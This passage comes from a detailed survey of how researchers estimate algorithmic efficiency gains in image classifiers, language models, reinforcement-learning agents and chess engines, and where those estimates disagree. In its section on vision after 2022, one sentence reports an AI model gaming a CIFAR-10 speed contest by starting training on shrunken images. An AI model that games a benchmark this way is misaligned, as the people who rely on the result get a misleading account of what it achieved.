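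The share of improvement that the model attributes to algorithms falls because later networks used much more compute and many more images. The model assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate throughout, so the falling share is not evidence that good ideas were running out.

### Why 16 months and nine months differ

If efficiency doubled every nine months, it would increase about 650-fold in seven years, 15 times the gain Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the difference, but neither is fully convincing.

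They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is so easy a target that it understates progress. Their model does give shorter halving times for harder targets, falling from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84% and 0.7 at 88%. But 60% is close to AlexNet's level, and 7.7 months is still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16, so the easy target can't explain the gap between the two estimates. The tenfold spread also comes almost entirely from the 88% figure, which depends on extrapolating how 2012 methods would perform at scales nobody tried.

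Hernandez and Brown's own check on the choice of target is also doubtful. Their doubling time of 17 months at ResNet-50's accuracy is based on a tenfold saving in compute. But OpenAI's published table lists 17 and 0.75 units of compute for that comparison, a factor of 23, which would put the doubling time under a year. If the table is right and the stated saving is wrong, progress at the harder target was noticeably faster, as Erdil and Besiroglu would expect.

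Their other explanation is that an old network retrained with modern software benefits from faster libraries, which hides some progress. But faster libraries hardly affect a FLOP count, which is what Hernandez and Brown used. Erdil and Besiroglu also mostly counted FLOPs, which they calculated from each network's design and training length. Software speed could affect their estimates where they had to infer compute from hours of chip time.

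A more likely reason is that the two methods compare different things. Hernandez and Brown trained networks to an accuracy that most of them reached early in training, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu took each model at the size its designers intended, so their estimate can include gains from methods that help only at scale. Karpathy's experiment supports this explanation. A miniature Transformer with about as many parameters and FLOPs as the 1989 network did worse than the convolutional design, and he judged that residual connections and batch normalization matter only in much larger networks. The statistical method also has a bias, because its year term includes any improvement over time other than more compute or more images, such as more careful tuning. Because compute budgets grew over the same years, it is also hard to separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of scale, a problem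 that Gundlach and colleagues raise about similar estimates for language models.

Epoch AI calls the two results consistent because 16 months lies within the interval of four to 25 months, but an interval that wide would be consistent with almost any plausible rate. The 44-fold saving is more reliable because it comes from actual training runs, but it applies to one easy target. The nine-month estimate may be closer to the truth for large models, but it is much less certain.

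### After 2022

Both studies are now dated, and no 2025 or 2026 estimate of the yearly rate of progress in vision seems to have replaced them. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would track efficiency records publicly, but in mid-2025 the vision list in its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* still ended with the EfficientNet results of May 2019. Enthusiasts still compete for speed on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an AI model cutting the running time by starting on shrunken images.

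Forecasters therefore still use the old nine-month estimate. Tadepalli gives it a weight of one sixth in his October 2026 figure for overall AI efficiency. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, converts it to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and treats this as evidence of roughly 10,000-fold progress since 2014, though for vision the last part of that decade is extrapolated.

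The best recent evidence concerns only the training algorithm, which includes the rule for adjusting the weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which 18 entries competed to train fixed networks to fixed targets fastest on identical hardware. On an ImageNet task with a vision Transformer, the winning entry, Distributed Shampoo, needed 43% of the allotted time, while a well-tuned standard method needed 91%, so the winner was about twice as fast. Its average advantage was 28% across all eight tasks, only two of which were ImageNet classification.

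Only one entry reliably reached the target on the other ImageNet task, which used a ResNet. Distributed Shampoo and the standard method each reached it in at least one of five repeats but narrowly missed in others, so both counted as failures under the rules. Both would have succeeded if the target had been slightly lower.

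## Measuring progress in language models from published results

Retraining old models to a common score, as Hernandez and Brown did with image networks, would be far too expensive for large language models. Most researchers have instead collected the training compute, release date and performance of many models from published results, and inferred how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen.

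The smallest comparison of this kind uses two models. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, to match its performance on a standard English-to-French test. That is about six doublings of efficiency in three years, or one every six months. But the Transformer became famous because it was unusually good, so a comparison that ends with it probably overstates the typical rate of progress.

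Two procedures use more of the data. Anson Ho, who has led much of this work, calls them "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

To estimate the rate of progress, a researcher first picks a level of capability. This is usually a narrow band of scores or a minimum score, because few models have exactly the same score. The researcher then lists the models that reach that level in order of release and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. Finally, the researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates, and the slope gives the rate of progress.

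Suppose that four hypothetical models qualify.

| Release | Training compute (FLOPs) | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 10^25 | 25.0 |
| July 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | 24.6 |
| January 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 24.5 |
| July 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 23.9 |

The best-fitting line falls by 0.68 a year. Since 10^0.68 is about 4.8, the compute needed for this level is falling by a factor of 4.8 a year, halving every 5.3 months. Without the last model, the line falls by only 0.52 a year, a factor of 3.3. Lines fitted to real results often use no more models than this example.

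The method fails badly when releases are close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month later and performed about as well with around five times less training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year. Annualizing also raises any error in the compute estimates to the twelfth power. If the true saving were fourfold, the yearly factor would be about 17 million.

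The apparent fivefold improvement in that month arose because two companies had developed their methods separately, and the less efficient one happened to release its model first. Drawing the line this way assumes that the first model to reach a level used the best methods of its day, but that model may just have had the largest budget.

Comparisons over longer periods are safer, because a fivefold difference between two companies matters much less when it is spread over several years. Ho's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ho used the scores of other GPT models, leaving out those trained to reason at length, to estimate how much extra compute raises scores on that exam. The result is an efficiency improvement of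 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to roughly 30 to 3,000 times over five years, so the estimate is very uncertain even though the comparison is fairly clean. The comparison would also overstate progress at the frontier if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on the outputs of a larger model.

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues fitted trend lines to models with similar performance. Efficiency doubled every 14.9 months among models about as good as Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, but every 5.9 months among those about as good as GPT-2. With so few models at each performance level, the estimates differed by a factor of 2.5 depending on the level chosen. The researchers kept the trend lines as a rough check and relied on a statistical model that could use all the data at once.

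### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. They could use about 231 of these, published between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. The perplexity scores came from tests on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. To stop a few papers from dominating the data, they used at most three models from each.

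They began with the Chinchilla scaling law and let both of its penalties, for a finite model and for finite data, shrink every year:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

As in the original law, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. α and β set how quickly the penalties fall as the model and the data grow. The constants A and B have separate values for each test. Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ a reference year. α_year and β_year are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the penalties. Ho and colleagues dropped E, the loss that no model could remove, from their preferred version because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Including it made little difference to the doubling time.

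In this formula, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(α_year/α) and D by e^(β_year/β). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two ratios. The preprint's central estimates are 0.004 for α_year, 0.068 for α, 0.036 for β_year and 0.040 for β. Effective parameters therefore grow at 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90. Together, they make effective compute grow at 0.96 a year, which is a factor of 2.6 a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. Bootstrapping gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months.

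The combined effect of α_year and β_year is much better determined than the split between them, because one tended to be high when the other was low across the bootstrap resamples. Neither is clearly different from zero. Taken literally, these numbers mean that nearly all the progress came from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters, but that split is uncertain.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions by leaving out one language model at a time and testing how well each version predicted that model's loss. Their preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Some versions let the exponents change over time, so that better methods reduce the compute needed by a larger factor at larger scales, and these predicted almost as well. The data therefore can't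 establish that the gain is the same at every scale, although the headline rate is calculated on that assumption.

The formula also assumes a steady pace. To test this, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after a cutoff at the start of 2017, but the difference was usually small for other cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. They see no strong evidence of a lasting acceleration, but say they could easily have missed a modest one with their data.

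Extrapolating the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. This figure comes from the formula, not from observation. Nothing in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, which is unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 would have paid to train a model large enough to show one. Over the same years, the actual compute used in training grew about a million-fold, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

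Other changes in how researchers trained and tested models could also have affected the trend. Newer models can use more preceding text, which helps them predict the next word. By a rough calculation, the yearly benefit could be 10 to 60% as large as the whole yearly gain measured for algorithms. Correcting for different ways of splitting text into tokens barely changed the estimate, giving a doubling time of 8.0 months.

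### Why the published interval changed

The study's preprint gives a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 gives the same eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level should make an interval narrower, so the widening must have another cause.

The two intervals differ mainly because they cover different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred formula alone and reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of language models. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled the results of many formulas, so the interval also reflects doubt about which formula is right.

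| Version | What the estimate covers | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| Preprint | ten best formulas | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| Conference | preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference | all the formulas compared | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) |

The main text of the conference version describes the last interval as a 95% interval, but the abstract and appendix describe it as 90%. Ho later wrote in an essay that the wider interval also came from updated data, and that Parker Whitfill, an MIT economist, had found a bug in the code that made little difference to the numbers.

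The preprint's interval is a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year, and the conference version's is 1.5 to 64. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, but the wider interval is still the better one to quote because nobody knows which formula is correct.

### The Transformer and Chinchilla in years of progress

The same model can estimate the value of a single innovation if there is enough data from before and after it. The dataset contained 103 Transformers and 127 models of other kinds, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every Transformer by an extra factor fitted to the data. In the preprint, this factor lowered the predicted loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, that small reduction corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The conference version puts the gain at 9.6,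 with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

The Transformer's 7.2-fold gain equals 2.8 doublings, or almost two years of ordinary progress at one doubling about every eight months. The gain is much smaller than the 61-fold saving in translation, but that figure is for a different task and includes everything else that changed between 2014 and 2017. The sevenfold figure may also be too low, because Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text that each model could read.

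The researchers calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule saves without using the dataset. For a given compute budget, they worked out the lowest loss achievable under the older Kaplan rule, then how little compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The saving was 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for one the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Developers had been following something close to the older rule, since GPT-3 and PaLM were both trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Epoch AI, in its summary of the study, equates the Chinchilla rule with 8 to 16 months of progress, or one to two doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

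### When some laboratories have better methods

The formula implies that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be true, because it would mean that university researchers in 2025 had algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Random differences between laboratories would do little harm, but differences bias the result if a laboratory's methods also influence how much data or compute it uses. This seems likely, because laboratories test their methods in small experiments before committing to a large run.

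The bias could go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have low losses partly because of the methods, but the fit attributes the whole advantage to the data. It then overestimates how much data help and underestimates yearly progress. If laboratories with better methods instead train on less data, because they can already beat their rivals without more data, the fit underestimates how much data help and overestimates progress.

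Whitfill finds a hint in the exponent β that Ho and colleagues overestimated progress. They estimated β at 0.04, but experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The exponential growth rate of effective data is β_year/β, so using the experimental value would make it about nine times smaller. Effective data would then grow by about 10% a year instead of 146%, and would take seven years to double instead of nine months.

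Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are other possible reasons for the gap, which Ho and colleagues had already noticed. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs, and in that range the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws have similar slopes despite their very different exponents. A growth rate of 10% a year is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, where even the low end of Ho's range amounts to a 30-fold gain in five years.

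To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true growth rate of 0.45 a year. The fit gave a rate of 0.165 when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5. A moderate correlation could therefore double the estimated rate or cut it by more than half in these simulations, though the exact figures depend on how much the laboratories are assumed to differ. In his 2026 essay, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

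Grok 4 and GPT-5 are an extreme case of the same problem, so drawing lines doesn't avoid it. Whitfill recommends experiments, or data in which a laboratory's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

### Estimates from model families

A partial remedy is to estimate the effect of compute by comparing models from the same family. Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, trained with the same methods on the same kind of data, so differences in their performance come mainly from compute.

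Ho, Denain and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. This is the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute in FLOPs, k the capability gained as compute grows, and b the quality of the software. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, each model's capability and compute determine its b. Among models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

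The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better software must account for more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why the figure for Llama 3.1 is so low, and they trust it less than the others. Each family has only four models, so the central estimate of 6 depends on how compute affected 12 models from one company.

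Other reasonable choices raised or lowered the estimate. Taking k from all models with known compute, not just families, gave a rate of 2.7 to 3.5 a year. That is probably too low, because later models tend to have more compute and better software, so the fit attributes some of the software's benefit to compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and date gave 20, but compute and date rise together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects either. Following the models with the best software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, gave 9. Lines drawn through the models that used the least compute gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

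Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also used families but measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where all the growth rates are logarithmic. Within a family the algorithms stay the same, so comparing its members gives γ. Once γ is known, whatever growth in time horizon the extra compute can't explain is due to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A single value of γ fitted both quite well, although the largest models did slightly worse than it predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, leaving the largest with relatively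 little data for their size.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's list of estimates rounds this to 3, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. The agreement with the 2024 study is mildly reassuring, since the two use different measures of performance. But Whitfill and colleagues had only two families to work with, and inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

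### Catching up with recent models

The fastest estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher aimed to measure catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025, including the effects of training after pretraining. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks, then fitted a trend line through recent models for each minimum score from 5 to 60 in steps of five.

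The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with more weight on the levels Scher trusted more, gives a factor of about 60. The lines range from a factor of 2 to 30,000. The largest figure is for a minimum score of 45, which Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. Without Grok 3, the rate at that level is still more than a factor of 3,000 a year, so Grok 3 isn't the only problem with the estimate.

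Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. He also suspected that most of the effect came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers he thought had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still preferred the median, and suggested separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient leaders.

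Several features of the method raise the estimate. Each line includes only the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is more likely to appear on it. An early version of the analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year, before Scher found and corrected some of these underestimates. GPT-4 is also the first model on the lines for the four lowest scores, from 5 to 20, because Scher had no compute figures for the weaker models that probably reached some of those scores earlier. The index also includes recent benchmarks that developers of older models could not have aimed for.

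Two other issues complicate the comparison with earlier rates. The compute figures mostly leave out training after pretraining, but the scores include its benefits. Scher expects the missing compute to be under a tenth of the total for most of the models. Reasoning models also get their high scores partly by using more compute when they answer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from moving compute to inference.

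Taking other evidence into account, Scher's own estimate is that catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher and Shah turned out to disagree only slightly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, scored 65.9 in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs would be enough for a score of 65. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold saving, and agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

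### How far the estimates agree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". Amodei can see unpublished results from a leading laboratory, but his figure is only rough. The personal best guess in Ho's essay is 10x a year. The table lists both guesses with the published estimates.

| Source | Basis | Yearly factor | Range |
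|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | formula fitted to loss | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability scores and model families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizons and model families | 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher | lines, adjusted by judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Amodei | informal guess | 4 | none given |
| Ho, 2026 | judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

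The rates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. The studies of capability include at least some of the gains from training after pretraining, and Ho's best guess is meant to include all of those gains and the compute used to get them. Scher's figure is for developers following a leader, who can learn from the leader's outputs. The table is therefore not evidence that progress sped up from 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

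The rows are also less independent than they look. The same researchers produced several of them, and both Scher's lines and the 2025 study of capability use Epoch AI's compute estimates. The rows do support a rate of several times a year, which is also Ho's reading. Ho doesn't put much weight on the exact number, writing that it could change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". Newer work has not clearly replaced that estimate. Of the studies listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in late November 2026, none that came after Ho's essay has a new yearly rate in its title.

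Ho also sees a problem with the best guess of 10-fold a year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet both models are Transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and that a few innovations saved more and more compute as training runs grew. Both ideas are hard to test with published results, because the newest models usually have the best data, the most compute and the latest methods all at once.

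## Measuring progress in games and reinforcement learning

Image classifiers and language models learn mostly from existing data, whereas in reinforcement learning a program called an agent produces its own data by acting. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, sometimes receives a reward, and adjusts its network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Because it isn't given the right answers, it may need an enormous number of attempts. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 21 million games in training. As Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

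A sample is one step of an agent's experience. Simulated games provide samples quickly and at almost no cost. One Atari simulator can generate more than 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. Collecting samples from a robot is slow and expensive, and the robot may break in the process. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, therefore treats samples as the resource that matters most for uses outside simulation. An agent that needs S samples to reach a given score on a given task has a sample efficiency of 1/S.

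### Saving samples by spending compute

An agent can store its experience and learn from the same sample many times. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of experience. DQN, the early Atari agent, made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, which makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN. Other agents learn a model of the game and train partly inside it. All of these methods learn more from each sample by doing more computation.

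In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions. They used Atari 100k, a test that allows an agent 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester, but training took about eight times as much compute.

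This result is progress in sample efficiency, but possibly a step backwards in compute efficiency. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 to save money. In the original BBF experiments, a ratio of 8 was enough to score above 1, and it takes only about four times as much compute as a ratio of 2. Extra compute doesn't always help. A single network about as large as the five copies combined used 14 times as much compute as BBF and scored only 0.72.

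Two agents with the same sample efficiency can also differ greatly in how much computation they need for training. Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero reaches about the same score as BBF from the same two hours of play. It trains in 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores, while BBF takes 10 hours on half a GPU and a single CPU core.

### Doubling times for Atari and simulated robots

Dorner measured the trend from published training curves, without running new experiments. These curves plot an agent's score against the samples it has used, so they show how many samples the agent needed to first reach each target score. For every publication, the fit includes the best sample efficiency known on that date, even if the publication didn't improve the record. Long periods without progress therefore slow the fitted trend.

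The Atari targets are the median scores of four older agents over 57 games. The other tasks use simulated robots that have to walk, run, spin an object or catch a ball. In some tasks the agent receives the exact positions and speeds of the robot's parts (the state), while in others it must work out the state from a picture alone.

| Tasks | Targets | Doubling time | Average | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
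| Atari, from pixels | 4 | 10 to 18 months | 13 months | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Simulated robots, from state | 10 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Simulated robots, from pixels | 12 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months | 2.5 to 8 |

The last row is the least reliable. Its benchmark dates only from 2018, so the trend covers about two and a half years. If the trend continued at the same pace, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible.

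Here too, the doubling time depends on the choice of target, but a higher target can make it either shorter or longer. On all five state-based tasks, the higher of the two target scores gave the shorter doubling time. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was 8 months at the higher score and 24 months at the lower. On Atari, the two stronger baselines gave longer doubling times than the two weaker ones.

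The fitting method can matter even more. For C51, the strongest Atari baseline agent, the headline figure is 17.8 months. Fitting only the dates when the record changed gives 1.2 months, because this method ignores the long flat stretches. Treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 gives 42.6 months. The record for this target had changed only once in three years, so there was hardly a trend to fit. The other three Atari targets are much less sensitive to the fitting method.

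Part of the measured progress came from researchers starting to focus on sample efficiency. Designers of early agents wanted high final scores and had little reason to use fewer samples, which were readily available. Rainbow, an agent from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient when data was limited after researchers retuned it, mainly by making more updates per step. One of the retuned versions used 32 times as much compute per sample. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that DQN-type agents with one simple change could match their usual results in games such as Pong with 5 to 10% of the data. It concludes that newer methods only appeared more efficient. That conclusion is too strong for the whole record, since Dorner's Atari trend also includes new methods, but the result is a good reason to distrust gains over an untuned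 baseline.

Developers also used far more samples over the same period. The largest Atari training runs grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or from 39 days of continuous play to 48 years. The best median score doubled every 12 months with no limit on frames, but every 23 months at a fixed 200 million frames. Dorner infers that roughly half the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

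Progress on Atari was uneven, with little improvement for more than a year and a half around 2016. Researchers then introduced agents that predict the whole range of possible future rewards instead of just the average, and others quickly refined the idea and combined it with older ones. Dorner suggests that a breakthrough of this kind opens up a new set of easy improvements. Nobody had beaten the 2018 sample-efficiency record on the full 57 games by August 2020, when the study's data end.

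### Atari after 2020

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human tester on Atari 100k, by both the mean and the median score. Its median was 109% of the human level, against 96% for DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much data. DQN's mean was slightly higher, at 220% against 194%. Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by modifying MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game, to change how it learns that model. MuZero's model learns mainly from rewards and estimates of future reward, which are single numbers and often zero. EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with the actual one, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

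BBF, which does not plan ahead, repeated the 500-fold saving in 2023. The 26 games in Atari 100k are relatively easy, so Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 29 harder games they had not used to design it. It roughly matched DQN on both sets. They also describe the result as two hours of play against 256, which would be a 128-fold saving, and don't reconcile this with the 500-fold figure.

The table converts these results into doubling times, counting DQN from its publication in February 2015.

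| Comparison | Games | Saving in samples | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to EfficientZero | 26 | 500-fold | 81 months | 9 months |
| DQN to BBF | 55 | 500-fold (or 128-fold) | 99 months | 11 months (or 14) |
| Agent57 to MEME | 57 | 200-fold | 30 months | 4 months |

The first two rows fit Dorner's range fairly well, which is some evidence that the Atari trend continued to 2023, but we can infer little about compute from them. BBF needed 500 times fewer steps than DQN but made 32 times as many updates per step, so it made about 16 times fewer updates in total. Each update also involved a much larger network, so the saving in FLOPs was well under 16-fold, if there was one.

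The third row needs more caution. *Agent57* (2020) describes the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games, including a few on which every earlier general method had failed. It needed 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called MEME that did the same with 390 million. Agent57 learns 32 styles of play, some more exploratory than others, and trains each style only on the experience that style produced, whereas MEME trains all 32 on all the experience.

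The 200-fold figure depends on the slowest game for each agent. The saving on individual games ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35-fold. Using the median would lengthen the doubling time to about six months. DeepMind built both agents, and Agent57's designers had been aiming for generality, so there was probably a lot of inefficiency to remove. However, Kapturowski and colleagues argue that a two-hour limit steers researchers towards games that are easy to explore. Atari 100k could therefore miss progress on games that are hard to explore.

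Results from 2026 don't clearly extend the trend. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.93 on Atari 100k for a new agent and 1.25 for DreamerV3, an older agent that learns inside its own model of the game. Both are below the 1.94 that EfficientZero reached in 2021. The agents differ in purpose and compute, so the lower scores are not evidence of decline, and a line through the newest published scores would not measure progress. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) returns to training on 200 million frames, using a set of challenging games. Its agent, Wayfarer, roughly matches or beats DreamerV3 on every summary measure when scores are averaged over all of training, but compares less well when only the last tenth counts. None of these papers gives a new doubling time.

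### Go and Dota

Estimates in FLOPs are much rarer. Hernandez and Brown made two for games alongside their work on image networks, and each estimate compares only two systems.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compared AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that had learned without human examples. AlphaZero used an estimated 4.4 times less compute over its full training run, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It therefore needed about eight times less compute to reach the same level (4.4 × 700,000/390,000). This gain took roughly a year, so efficiency doubled about every four months.

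The other pair comes from Dota 2, a five-against-five video game. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019, after ten months of training. OpenAI then trained a new copy from scratch, called Rerun, which reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. The systems were only two months apart, which implies a doubling time of 25 days. But a yearly rate calculated from so short a gap means little, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

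The fivefold saving is also hard to interpret. During the original training, the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, and the developers repeatedly altered the network. Rerun used the final network and a fixed version of the game from the start, so some of the saving came from not having to work out what to build.

Pairs like these are also poor evidence of a trend because the same research group produced both systems, so the gain reflects how much that group had left to improve. Hernandez and Brown put the results in a separate category for this reason and because the periods were short. They still think the gains are informative, because a further threefold gain in Go or fivefold gain in Dota, spread over five years, would have exceeded the rate they measured for image classification.

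### Chess engines

Old chess programs still run, which allows a more direct comparison. A chess engine searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. When an old and a new engine play on the same machine with the same thinking time, any difference in strength comes from software. Experimenters can then give the new engine less time, or the old one more, until they are equally strong. The ratio of their thinking times is the compute-equivalent gain. This is a gain in inference efficiency, since the engines use this compute to choose moves.

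Researchers usually express playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 0.91.

*Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a version of the leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish 8 played at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with no more compute than a 1997 home computer, according to the author's summary in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The author estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a PC sold in 1994, and puts the gap at two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

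The most usable estimate of the rate of progress comes from a forum thread, *Software vs hardware* (2022), which quotes a calculation by Vondele, a Stockfish developer. The calculation compares Stockfish 2, from about the end of 2010, with the version current in early 2022. Someone using the old engine on the best processor of 2010 would have needed over 4,000 times as long to get analysis of similar strength. Vondele attributes a factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware. Over some 11 years, that means software efficiency doubled every 15 months, or grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, while hardware speed took about 40 months to double. The thread doesn't describe the test games behind the figure, so the estimate is rough, though Vondele is well placed to make it.

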